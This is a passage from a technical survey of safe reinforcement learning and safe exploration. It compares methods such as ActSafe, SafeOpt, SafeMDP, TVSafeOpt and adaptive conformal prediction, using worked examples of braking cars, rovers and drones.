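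The experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. If one model in 100 were close enough, 30 would include a close one with probability 26%, and five with probability 5%. Vignola and colleagues explain that the formula covers the worst case for a very general class of systems and that far fewer models sufficed in practice. A plausible reason is that the samples only have to include a model at least as demanding as reality for the policy in question. For example, if the car's brakes actually slow it at 6 m/s², a sampled model with 5 m/s² protects it well without being close to the truth. But no theorem gives the number of samples needed, so the choice of 30 is based on experience with these tasks.

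### Requiring a minimum of information

To ensure exploration, the second condition in each episode requires the model's total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory, which ActSafe maximizes, to reach a set threshold. The agent takes the most rewarding policy that meets this threshold. Once the delivery car's trips on the main road had become too predictable, it would leave that road and choose the most rewarding trip that was still informative enough.

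If no safe policy reaches the threshold, the model is accurate for all of them, so the agent can stop exploring and maximize reward alone. Vignola and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of γ³/ε² episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best policy that has a small safety margin and is connected to the starting policies. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost also stays within the budget in every episode. One δ accounts for the confidence ranges and the other for the chance that no sampled model is close.

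The threshold in the theorem depends on constants that are hard to estimate, so the researchers set it by hand and kept it fixed. When it was too high, no policy could reach it, the condition switched off early, and the agent became greedy. When it was very low, learning took longer. A poor choice reduces reward but doesn't affect the safety condition.

### Results in simulation and on the race car

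On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training in all five runs and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the mean model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, the full algorithm also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes only exploring.

Even these tests depart from the theorem, because the main experiments drew each predicted transition separately instead of drawing whole functions. This is faster but leaves no single model that could be close to the truth. In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues drew whole functions from the prior, as the theory requires, and saw no violations. Redrawing the functions from the updated model before each episode led to small violations on the cart.

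For larger problems, an ensemble of five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process and was trained on recorded data before the agent began to act. In 25 runs of each of five simulated tasks, the agent stayed within the cost limit throughout and earned more reward than SOOPER. An algorithm without a pessimistic safety check exceeded the limit on some tasks. Agents with larger ensembles stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward.

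On the race car, the algorithm started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but slow policy and then learned for 75 episodes per run. It achieved a higher reward than that policy while staying within its cost limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres, as in the SOOPER test. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates instead of checking each one had higher costs during training.

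### What each method proves, and what neural networks keep

| | As and colleagues | Prajapat and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety during learning | Expected cost within budget in every episode | Constraints satisfied at every step, without resets | Expected cost within budget in every episode |
| Limit on data | Order γ³/ε² episodes for each round of expansion | Order γ²/ε_c² plans, where ε_c may be much smaller than ε | Order γ³/ε² episodes |
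| Final reward | Within ε of the best policy reachable in H expansions | Within a multiple of ε of the best connected policy, over the planning horizon | Within ε of the best connected policy with a safety margin |
| Reason to explore | Uncertainty is the only goal of the first phase | Possible and guaranteed rewards still differ | Each episode must be informative enough |

The limits on data are hard to compare directly. SageDynX's limit contains a lower power of the information gain, but ε_c can shrink exponentially with the planning horizon if small differences between trajectories grow, as Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge. The two episodic methods avoid this exponential dependence by assuming Gaussian noise, which masks small prediction errors, but in exchange they guarantee only an average.

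In all three proofs, safety comes from restricting the agent to a set of certified policies, and exploration only affects which of them it chooses. A bad exploration rule can waste time, but it cannot make an uncertified policy available. The same separation is possible with neural networks, since the software can still reject every policy that any member of an ensemble predicts will violate the constraints.

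The guarantee does not carry over to ensembles, because it needs a model set that contains the true model, or at least one sampled model close to it, and using an ensemble doesn't ensure either. The image-based version of ActSafe also replaces the search for the worst model with a penalty on uncertainty whose size is tuned by hand.

The limits on data and the reward guarantees fail for another reason. They rely on the Gaussian process's uncertainty falling at a known rate, and only where the agent has relevant data. An ensemble's networks can come to agree without such data. An agent that stops exploring when its networks agree may therefore stop too early, because they can agree about a bridge it has never tested. Prajapat and colleagues note that their proofs would cover any model with a valid error bound and a comparable limit on how long it can remain uncertain. Neither is available yet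 for neural networks.

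## Detecting and correcting a wrong model

A method with a sound proof can still end up with a wrong model, because the proof assumes that the true dynamics belong to the model set and, usually, that they never change. If brakes wear or a road freezes, for example, data that were accurate when the agent collected them can become misleading.

### Signs of a wrong model

The car's deceleration in each stop in the earlier example is b + w, where w is at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Readings of 5.5, 6.1 and 5.2 m/s² narrowed b to between 5.6 and 5.7. But suppose the brakes are wearing out, and b was 5.7 in the first two stops, 5.5 in the third and 5.3 in a fourth. The fourth stop gives a reading of 4.9. The table compares a car that treats b as constant with one that allows b to change by up to 0.3 m/s² between stops. The distances shown are what each car needs for its next stop from 10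 m/s.

| Reading (m/s²) | b if constant | Distance needed | b at the next stop if it can drift | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 11.1 m | 4.7 to 6.3 | 11.9 m |
| 6.1 | 5.6 to 6.0 | 9.8 m | 5.3 to 6.6 | 10.4 m |
| 5.2 | 5.6 to 5.7 | 9.8 m | 5.0 to 6.0 | 11.1 m |
| 4.9 | No value fits | None | 4.7 to 5.7 | 11.9 m |

After the third stop, the first car's model set is the narrowest it has been, but it no longer contains the true model. The contradiction appears only with the fourth reading, which puts b between 4.4 and 5.4 and does not overlap the old range. If the car began that stop 9.8 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 2 m/s. A car that uses all of its permitted distance stops in time only if its deceleration is at least the predicted minimum, so the first reading below the predicted range comes from the first crash. The agent needs some slack beyond its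 computed margin to survive discovering an error.

If the model gives probabilities instead of strict bounds, one surprising reading is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. Ranges that should contain 95% of readings will miss about one in twenty even when the model is right. Fifteen misses in 100 independent readings would be strong evidence of an error, but the agent would have to avoid a safety failure through all fifteen to collect it.

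Neither sign can appear where the agent takes no readings. In the earlier example of ice near the wall, the model can stay wrong for years without its set becoming empty, until the car first needs the last few metres before the wall.

### Repairs after a contradiction

An empty model set proves that some assumption is false but doesn't identify which one. Perhaps b is constant and the noise is stronger than assumed. The smallest noise bound consistent with all four readings is 0.6 m/s². Under that bound, b can only be 5.5, and the required stopping distance is 10.2 m, exactly the distance that the fourth stop took. But this bound was chosen to fit the past readings, so its fit to them is no reason to expect the next reading to fit too. Widening the set restores the guarantee only if there are independent grounds for the new bound.

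The car can also discard its data and restart from the prior range of 4.5 to 7.5 m/s². The original guarantee then applies again if b is still in that range and the car's state is safe under that range. At 10 m/s, the car must be at least 12.5 m from the wall. A car closer than that may have no safe plan, just as an unexpected event can make a predictive controller's optimization problem infeasible, so it is best to restart while parked.

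Switching to the fallback policy keeps the agent safe only if the fallback doesn't depend on whatever has failed. The car's fallback is full braking, so worn brakes weaken it too.

### What survives a partly wrong model

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) shows that a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong almost everywhere. The system is subject to an unknown disturbance, such as wind, and a Gaussian process is used to compute a likely range for the disturbance in each state. A safety function V(s) gives the smallest margin to the failure set that the system would reach from s if it followed the best safe policy against the worst disturbances in those ranges. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the estimated safe set.

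The usual proof requires the ranges to be right everywhere, but the 2017 proof requires this only along a single contour, the states where V equals some number c ≥ 0. A system that starts inside the contour would have to cross it to reach danger, and on the contour the safe policy can prevent V from falling. If a drone has V = 3 m and the ranges are right wherever V = 1 m, the safe policy can keep V at or above 1 m, even if the ranges are wrong elsewhere. However, the drone must switch to that policy before it crosses the last contour where the ranges are right, and that contour's location is unknown.

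Recomputing V can take minutes, so the framework checks the old ranges against new readings in the meantime. It calculates λ(s), the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance in the current state lies in the range used to compute V. The learned policy may act only while V(s) > 0 and λ(s) is above a threshold. Suppose the range for the car's deceleration at some spot was 5.6 to 6.4 m/s², based on a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. New readings shift the estimate to 5.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that the deceleration lies in the old range falls from 95% to 84%. If the threshold is 90%, the safe policy takes over.

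This check gives only a local guarantee that, with probability at least λ(s), the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment. A stronger check would estimate the probability that a whole contour is right, but the numerical methods available in 2017 could handle only about 25 points at once.

In a test of the local check, a real quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. When it met an unexpected disturbance, it switched to the safe policy, retreated and stayed within its limits. Without the check, the same situation could lead to a violation. The quadrotor could react only after meeting the disturbance, so the method works only if the agent can detect the error in time.

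### Allowing for drift in advance

The second car in the table never met a contradiction because it widened its range before every stop. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, use the same idea in TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for systems that change while the algorithm tunes them. If a safety measurement can change by at most L per step, the algorithm updates its range C for each setting by

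Cₖ = (Cₖ₋₁ ⊕ [−L, L]) ∩ Qₖ,

where ⊕ widens the old range by L on both sides and Qₖ is the new range from the Gaussian process. Without fresh data the range keeps growing, so the agent must go on testing settings just to keep them certified.

TVSafeOpt also gives older data less weight by treating time as an extra input to the kernel. In one test, the correlation between two readings of the same setting fell to 61% after 15 steps and 14% after 30.

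With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that TVSafeOpt certifies is safe at every step. This guarantee requires a correct L and a norm bound for the unknown function, which now depends on time as well as on the setting. A sudden failure, such as a burst brake line, would exceed the limit L unless L were so large that the algorithm could certify almost no settings. The certified set can also become empty because no safe setting is left or the ranges have grown too wide. The algorithm then stops, and the engineers need another way to shut the system down.

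In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and cumulative regret was 75% higher. Since some settings that TVSafeOpt certified were unsafe, the theorem's conditions probably did not hold in this test. Li and colleagues admit that L is hard to estimate and offer a variant that leaves it out of the safety test.

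Researchers have also developed cruder ways of discarding old data, such as using only recent data or resetting at fixed intervals, but for problems without safety constraints. A 2024 method restarts from a backup policy when it detects a change, but Li and colleagues warn that it may miss some changes.

### Restarts and forecasts in reinforcement learning

For CMDPs, the strongest results bound the total violation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys this work and describes a 2023 algorithm by Ding and Lavaei that periodically restarts its estimates. The dynamics, rewards and costs may vary, but the algorithm must be given a limit on how much they change, called the variation budget. Its guarantee bounds regret and constraint violation, and applies to expected cost. Wei and colleagues (2023) use two levels of restarts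 and don't need to know the budget in advance.

Almost all the methods in the survey allow some violations, and most assume smoothness conditions that limit them to slow change. One of the two exceptions, by Yuan and colleagues (2025), blocks actions that lead toward unsafe states, but it must know each new task's unsafe states beforehand. Tomashevskiy considers this unrealistic for an agent that will face unforeseen tasks.

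Forgetting also causes problems when old conditions return. A car that discards its winter data in spring must learn about ice again the next winter. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared existing methods on three new benchmarks and found that they generally failed to satisfy the constraints and retain earlier skills at the same time.

An agent can also become more cautious before a change arrives. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that forecasts how far conditions will shift and divides this by the largest shift from which the agent has reliably recovered during training. If this ratio, ρ, exceeds 1, the method lowers the highest permitted risk from τ₀ to τ₀ − k(ρ − 1), where k is a constant. With τ₀ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, a ratio of 2 lowers the limit to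 0.2. In a simulated motorway merge with frequently changing traffic, the method reduced violations shortly after the changes. It offers no early protection against a change that the forecast misses.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

The methods so far need either a forecast or a limit on the rate of change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal prediction, which needs neither. It works with any prediction model, including a neural network, and adjusts the width of the model's predicted ranges according to how often the true value falls outside them.

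Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width of its prediction interval from past errors. If 90% of a model's past errors were below 0.9 m/s², a margin of 0.9 m/s² on either side of the next prediction should contain the true value about 90% of the time. This holds if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A drifting system breaks this condition, and so does an agent that moves into new situations as it learns.

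The adaptive version repeats the following steps, where α is the target share of misses and α(t) is the adjustable value used at step t:

1. Set the margin so that a share 1 − α(t) of the past errors lies within it.
2. Predict the next outcome, with this margin on either side.
3. Observe the outcome, and set error(t) to 1 if it lies outside the range and to 0 otherwise.
4. Update α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

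Here γ is a step size. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and α(1) = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s² and that the car doesn't add new ones. The margin is then 1 − α(t).

| Step t | α(t) | Margin (m/s²) | Actual error of the prediction (m/s²) | error(t) | α(t+1) |
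|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.940 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.025 |

If α(t) falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the range becomes empty and the next prediction must miss. So α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the hits and misses that move it must nearly balance. Gibbs and Candès derive from this that, after T steps,

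| (share of misses) − α | ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

In the example, the right-hand side is 19/T, so after 1,000 steps the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, no matter how the brakes have changed. In a test on stock market volatility with a 10% target, the adaptive ranges' miss rate stayed close to the target over two-year windows, while fixed ranges failed badly for one company during the 2008 financial crisis.

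### Why an average does not prevent a catastrophe

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data. It doesn't bound the risk at any particular step. After 100 steps in the example, the bound still allows a miss rate of 29%. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, an agent starting at α(1) = 0.1 could miss 23 times in a row before its margin became infinite.

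The rule also narrows the range after a long safe period. In the example, each hit raises α(t) by 0.005, so 180 hits in a row would shrink the margin from 0.9 to zero. This happens because the rule moves the long-run share of misses toward α whether the share is above or below it. The algorithm therefore takes more risk after a run without misses, even though a cautious engineer would be happy with no misses at all.

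A race car that makes 60 decisions a second with a 1% target miss rate would miss about 36 times a minute. Some misses are harmless, since the brakes may turn out stronger than predicted, but if one destroys the car, there are no later steps to average it out. The guarantee is useful when the agent can survive a miss, for example if a miss means entering a buffer zone a metre before the wall. The buffer must then be wide enough for several misses in a row, and the theorem can't be used to choose that width.

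### Conformal margins on a learned model

In July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, combined adaptive conformal prediction with a control barrier function. Their method, SafeCARL, learns a control-affine model and, after each step, compares the predicted value of the barrier condition with the real one. Adaptive conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin S, and the next action must satisfy

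ψ(predicted next state) ≥ 0.3 ψ(current state) + S.

The tests simulated a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Both models started with the wrong masses, and the quadrotor also faced an unmodelled wind. The target share of misses was 2%. The table shows how many of 100 repetitions stayed safe through all training episodes.

| Method | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint (an earlier algorithm, LC³) | 0% | 0% |
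| Barrier condition without the margin S | 19% | 0% |
| SafeCARL | 100% | 98% |

The margin clearly made the difference. But Zhou and colleagues state in their theorem that the condition holds at each step with probability at least 98%. The update rule doesn't ensure this, because it controls only the long-run average. Even if the theorem were right, a 2% risk at every step would allow far more failures than occurred in the tests. The results do show that the method can correct a wrong initial model, but the simulated dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the tests didn't cover whether it can follow a changing one.

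### A ceiling on the number of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses a similar rule to limit safety violations instead of prediction misses. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, tunes a system over a fixed number of trials and adjusts the multiplier β that sets the width of SafeOpt's ranges. A running score rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one, and β rises with the score. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite, so the algorithm can choose only settings the user knew to be safe at the start.

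If the safety measurements are exact, this guarantees that at most a fraction α of the trials is unsafe, whatever the constraint function looks like. With noisy measurements, the limit holds with a chosen probability, provided the user knows a bound on how often large noise occurs. The user no longer needs the norm bound that Fiedler and colleagues found hard to choose, but α must be above zero.

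In a simulation with the wrong kernel and a limit of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed below the limit throughout, whereas SafeOpt exceeded it for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP also found a slightly better setting, at 97.5% of the optimum compared with 94.5%. In another test, SAFE-BOCP recommended films, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each chosen limit. This kind of guarantee suits film recommendation because a single bad recommendation does little harm.

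The proof also assumes that the initial safe settings stay safe. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the only setting known to be safe at the start had become unsafe by step 30. SAFE-BOCP would respond to violations in that simulation by returning to that setting, causing another violation each time.

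## Learning an unknown constraint by measuring it

So far the agent has mostly known what is forbidden and has had to learn what its actions do. A Mars rover can face the reverse problem. Its engineers know how it drives, but not where the ground is too steep for it. The rover can find out by measuring the height of the ground wherever it goes. But it must stay on ground already known to be safe, so it needs a way to infer from its measurements there that it can go a little further.

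Papers on this problem usually express safety as a margin g that must not fall below zero. The margin is the constraint function with its sign reversed, g = −h.

### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

The standard method is SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm from earlier sections, which Sui and others introduced in 2015 and which Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended to several constraints. Each experiment with a setting a, such as a controller gain, gives noisy readings of its performance and its margin g(a). The algorithm starts from a safe seed, which is at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. A Gaussian process turns the readings into a lower bound l(a) and an upper bound u(a) on the margin of every setting. Like LoSBO, the algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant L, here for the margin. A new setting a′ joins the safe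 set if some setting a already in the set satisfies

l(a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ 0.

Suppose a test at a = 1 shows that the margin is between 0.6 and 0.8, and L is 2. Even if the margin falls as fast as L allows, it can't reach zero within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3, so the algorithm certifies every setting up to 1.3. The algorithm has to use the lower bound of 0.6. A raw reading of 0.7 would certify settings up to 1.35, but noise may have added 0.1 to it. The table shows further upward expansion, with each test at the edge of the certified range.

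| Setting tested | Lower bound on its margin | Distance certified beyond it | Largest certified setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 1.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.70 |
| 1.70 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.75 |

The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks. When measurements are noisy, the expansion stops slightly short of the true boundary, because a setting whose margin is smaller than the remaining measurement error may not be enough to certify any other setting as safe. If there are several constraints, a new setting must pass this test for each one.

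SafeOpt tests only two kinds of certified setting, expanders and potential maximizers. An expander is a certified setting that would enlarge the safe set if its margin equaled its upper bound. In the example, the upper bound at a = 1 is 0.8, which would certify settings up to 1.4. While the certified range ends at 1.3, another test at a = 1 could extend it. A setting with the same upper bound that lies a full unit from the nearest uncertified one cannot enlarge the set. A potential maximizer is a certified setting whose performance might still be the best of all certified settings. SafeOpt tests whichever expander or potential maximizer is the most uncertain.

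With probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and, after a number of tests of order β²γN/ε², the algorithm has found a setting whose performance is within ε of the best it could have certified from its seed. Here β and γ are the Gaussian process multiplier and the information gain, as before, and N is the number of settings in the largest set that repeated expansion could certify. The theorem covers only a finite grid of settings, and a finer grid increases N, which weakens the bound on the number of tests. The theorem also requires the norm bound, which engineers have no reliable way to choose.

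Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant in their experiments and certified a setting whenever l(a) ≥ 0. They argue that a wrong L makes the algorithm either unsafe or too cautious, and that the kernel already encodes a smoothness assumption. With this change, the safety proof still holds if the multiplier is valid, but the proof of full exploration does not. They also fixed the multiplier at 2, so the safety guarantee doesn't cover their experiments.

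They used this version to tune two gains of a real quadrotor that had to move one metre. The permitted range included gains that would certainly have crashed it. In 30 flights the algorithm never tried a gain that broke the limit, and it found gains that gave a smooth, fast response. In a second task, a version without the safety constraint explored more settings and eventually tried an unsafe one.

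### SafeMDP: getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other. A rover has to drive over whatever lies between two measurements, and it needs a way out afterwards. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adds these requirements to SafeOpt. It assumes a finite set of states and known, deterministic dynamics, so the rover knows which square of the map each move leads to. It may visit a new state only if

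1. SafeOpt's rule certifies the state's margin,
2. the rover can reach the state from the current safe set, and
3. it can get back to that set, in any number of moves, through states with certified margins.

The third condition rules out the crater from the earlier example. The algorithm can check this condition before the rover has seen the crater floor, because not finding a certified way back is enough to exclude the crater.

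With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never breaks the limit and, after finitely many measurements, certifies every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start with accuracy ε. The paper describes this as the first proof of full exploration for a Markov decision process with a safety constraint.

The experiment used a height map of a real 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The real rover can climb 30° slopes, but the researchers set the limit at 25°, or a rise of 0.47 m per square. Driving down steeper slopes was allowed, so the rover could enter the crater and be unable to climb out. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't look for expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. A version without the third condition soon got stuck, and one without the slope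 limit drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

These comparisons show that an explorer needs both conditions. They are weaker evidence of safety on new terrain, because the researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good coverage on this map.

### Exploring with realistic dynamics

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removes the grid, since systems such as cars don't move from square to square, and allows nonlinear dynamics. The agent knows the dynamics exactly and has to learn the constraint, which is the reverse of the setting in SageDynX, a method some of the same researchers developed later.

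The agent plans a trajectory that starts and ends in a known safe set, stays where the lower bound l is nonnegative, and passes through a point where u − l is at least ε. It measures the constraint at that point, updates its bounds and plans again. When no such trajectory exists, exploration is complete.

This happens after finitely many measurements because each one provides a minimum amount of information. If wₖ is the width of the range at the k-th measured point, then

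nε² ≤ Σₖ wₖ² ≤ Cβ²γ,

where C depends only on the noise. As with SageDynX, this keeps n finite for common kernels. Unlike the bounds for SafeOpt and SafeMDP, this one doesn't contain the number of grid points. The proof also works for any point that is uncertain enough. The earlier proofs required the most uncertain point, which may be at the far end of the explored area.

Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics doesn't guarantee full exploration. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, with an unknown obstacle ahead. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to detect it, but by then it can't turn back. Their theorem therefore assumes that the agent can move up to the edge of the certified region and still return. They show that this holds for systems that can make small corrections in every direction around a trajectory, which include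 many cars and drones. However, the proof assumes unlimited actuators and only outlines how to include limits.

The full algorithm, SageMPC, replans immediately after each measurement instead of returning to the safe set first. If it finds no informative point within reach, it follows the rest of its last plan back to the safe set. It can also limit its exploration to what a given goal requires, much as SageDynX does. In 40 simulated runs with a simple wheeled robot, every version explored all it could without a violation, and replanning made exploration faster.

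In further simulations, a car had to reach a goal among unknown obstacles. A stationary car is safe anywhere in the certified region, so each plan only had to end with a stop, and the planner could use a short horizon of 25 steps. In the hardest case, with a large obstacle in the way, the car took 146 measurements, and its slowest plan took about a quarter of a second to compute. When the goal itself was unsafe, the planner detected this and directed the car to the best place it could safely reach. The researchers drew the obstacles at random from a Gaussian process, so these environments had the smoothness that the theorem assumes, which a real car park with posts and kerbs may lack.

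### When actions don't always succeed

A rover may skid, so the same action can lead to different states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP to this case and assumes that the agent knows the probability of each outcome.

For a finite set of states, the S.S. Explorer algorithm redefines what it means for the agent to be able to return to the safe set. It begins with all states whose margins it can certify. It keeps a state only if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states still under consideration. Removing one state can make another unacceptable, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. From any state that remains, a skid can delay the agent's return but not prevent it. The agent may enter new territory only through actions that are certain to lead to one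 of these states.

For continuous states, the algorithm estimates the constraint over the whole distribution of possible next states. This version doesn't guarantee that the agent can return, so the agent can get stuck. The table compares S.S. Explorer with a modified version of a 2019 successor of SafeMDP. The successor plans as if every action will succeed, and Shinde and colleagues modified it to replan if its next intended state looked unsafe.

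| Simulated task | Earlier method: reached goal | Earlier method: broke the limit | S.S. Explorer: reached goal | S.S. Explorer: broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, finite states | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Rover, continuous states | 42% | 50% | 70% | 7% |
| Same, with limits relaxed when stuck | 48% | 51% | 88% | 10% |
| Arm pushing unknown objects | 36% | 51% | 76% | 0% |

The first task was extreme because the intended move succeeded only 35% of the time. Shinde and colleagues attribute most violations with continuous states to badly chosen kernel parameters. When the agent is stuck, it can narrow its confidence ranges by 1% at a time until it finds somewhere to go. This raised the success rate from 70% to 88%, but it also raised the violation rate.

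In the last task, a robot arm had to cross a table by pushing aside objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them by more than 18°. The algorithm described the arm's position relative to each object, so earlier readings remained useful after the object had moved. A real arm also pushed between partly filled cans in two arrangements without exceeding the limit. It was compared only with a robot that ignored the cans, so the test shows that the method can work on hardware more than it measures how well it works.

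### The price of staying safe

All these methods eventually find what they can safely reach, but an agent may lose a lot of reward before then. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024; published at ICML 2025) calculates how much. The learner chooses one action in each of T rounds, then learns the loss of every action in that round and receives a noisy measurement of the constraint for the action it chose. With high probability, it must satisfy the constraint in every round. Regret is measured against the best single action that would have been safe in every round.

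The safe learner keeps all constraint functions that fit the readings. An ordinary learning algorithm, not designed to ensure safety, then proposes an action that is safe under at least one of these functions. The safe learner replaces this action with one that is safe under all of them.

Suppose a motor can apply a force a between 0 and 5, each unit of force reduces the loss by 0.2, and the constraint is c·a ≤ 1 with c unknown. The safe learner scales each proposed force down to the largest force it can certify as safe.

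| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of c | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| Proposed force | 5 | 5 |
| Largest certified force | 2 | 4 |
| Extra loss from using the certified force | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Range of possible values of c·a at that force | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Caution costs the most in the early round, but the early round is also when a reading is the most informative. Sridharan and Yoo measure this trade-off in each round by

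V = (extra loss) − κ · (uncertainty about the constraint at the action used),

where κ is a price for information and the extra loss is the worst case over possible loss functions. In the example, κ = 1 makes V zero in both rounds, so the information pays for the caution. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the learner is safe in every round and

regret ≤ Σₜ Vₜ + κ·U + R + √(2T ln(1/δ)).

R is the regret of the ordinary algorithm. U bounds the learner's total uncertainty over all T rounds. U depends on how accurately the learner predicts the readings and on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each reading could still be a surprise after the earlier ones. The bound holds for every κ above zero, so κ can be chosen to minimize it.

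For linear constraints in d dimensions, scaling down keeps V at or below zero, and the regret is of order (d/b)√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here b is the radius of the region the learner knows to be safe at the start, so halving b doubles the bound. The best earlier result for this problem was of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

For some problems, the average of V stays above zero whatever replacement rule the learner uses. Under the theorem's conditions, no safe algorithm can then bring its average regret to zero. For example, suppose the constraint is c·a ≤ 0 and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. The reading there is zero plus noise for every value of c, so repeating that action teaches the learner nothing about the others, and it is never allowed to try them. A safe seed therefore has to include actions that give information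 about the constraint.

The result doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the next state. Sridharan and Yoo leave that extension to later work. For general classes of constraints, they prove that a suitable algorithm exists but don't give a computationally efficient one.

### Uncertain dynamics and an uncertain constraint

The rover's engineers may know neither where the ground is steep nor exactly where the rover will end up. Let ŝ be the predicted next state, and suppose the real one, s′, is at most e_s away from it. Let ĥ be the estimated constraint function, with an error of at most e_h at ŝ. If the true function h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

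h(s′) ≤ h(ŝ) + L·e_s ≤ ĥ(ŝ) + e_h + L·e_s.

The action is safe if the right-hand side is at most zero. The margin must cover the constraint's own error plus L times the error in the predicted state.

Suppose the slope limit is 25°, and the rover estimates a slope of 18° at its next stop, with an error of up to 2°. The slope changes by at most 3° per metre. If the rover can end up 1 m off target, the slope there is at most 18 + 2 + 3 = 23°, so the move is allowed. A position error of 2 m raises the worst case to 26°, which exceeds the limit. A better map alone won't always help, because even with a perfect map, a position error of 2.5 m gives a worst case of 18 + 7.5 = 25.5°.

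The second term grows with the length of the plan. If each step adds an error of 0.1 m and existing errors grow by 20% per step, the rover may be 2.6 m off after ten steps, and the margin for position alone rises from 0.3° to 7.8°. Feedback that steers the rover back toward its plan can keep this term small, as in robust predictive control. The probabilities of error also add, so if the dynamics bounds and the constraint bounds each hold with probability 99%, both hold with probability at least 98%.

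This inequality keeps a single action safe, but the agent must also learn enough to relax its limits. The exploration proof of Prajapat and colleagues requires the agent to measure the constraint where it is uncertain. An agent that drifts off course may measure it somewhere familiar and learn almost nothing about it. The argument behind SageDynX could help, because an agent that misses its target by a lot learns something about its dynamics. A combined proof would have to show that every trip improves the agent's estimate of the constraint or its dynamics by a minimum amount, and that both estimates stay valid while they change.

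S.S. Explorer handles part of this problem. It learns the constraint and treats uncertainty about the dynamics as random noise of a fixed size, which the user chooses. In the object-pushing task, when Shinde and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation of the arm's position from about 1.3 to 1.4 cm, violations fell from two in 55 trials to none, and successes fell from 45 to 42. These differences are small but in the direction the inequality predicts. The algorithm doesn't refine the noise estimate from data, so the caution caused by the noise remains however much data it collects.

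SafeOpt avoids adding the error of a dynamics model to the error of a constraint model. Its margin g(a) can be the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during a whole run with setting a. Each reading then reflects both the dynamics and the constraint, so the safety guarantee needs no separate model of either. But if someone moves the obstacle or adds weight to the robot, the old readings may be wrong for every setting, whereas an agent with two separate models would have to correct only one. Each reading also takes a complete run, and the method suits problems with only a few settings.

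### Learning from violations

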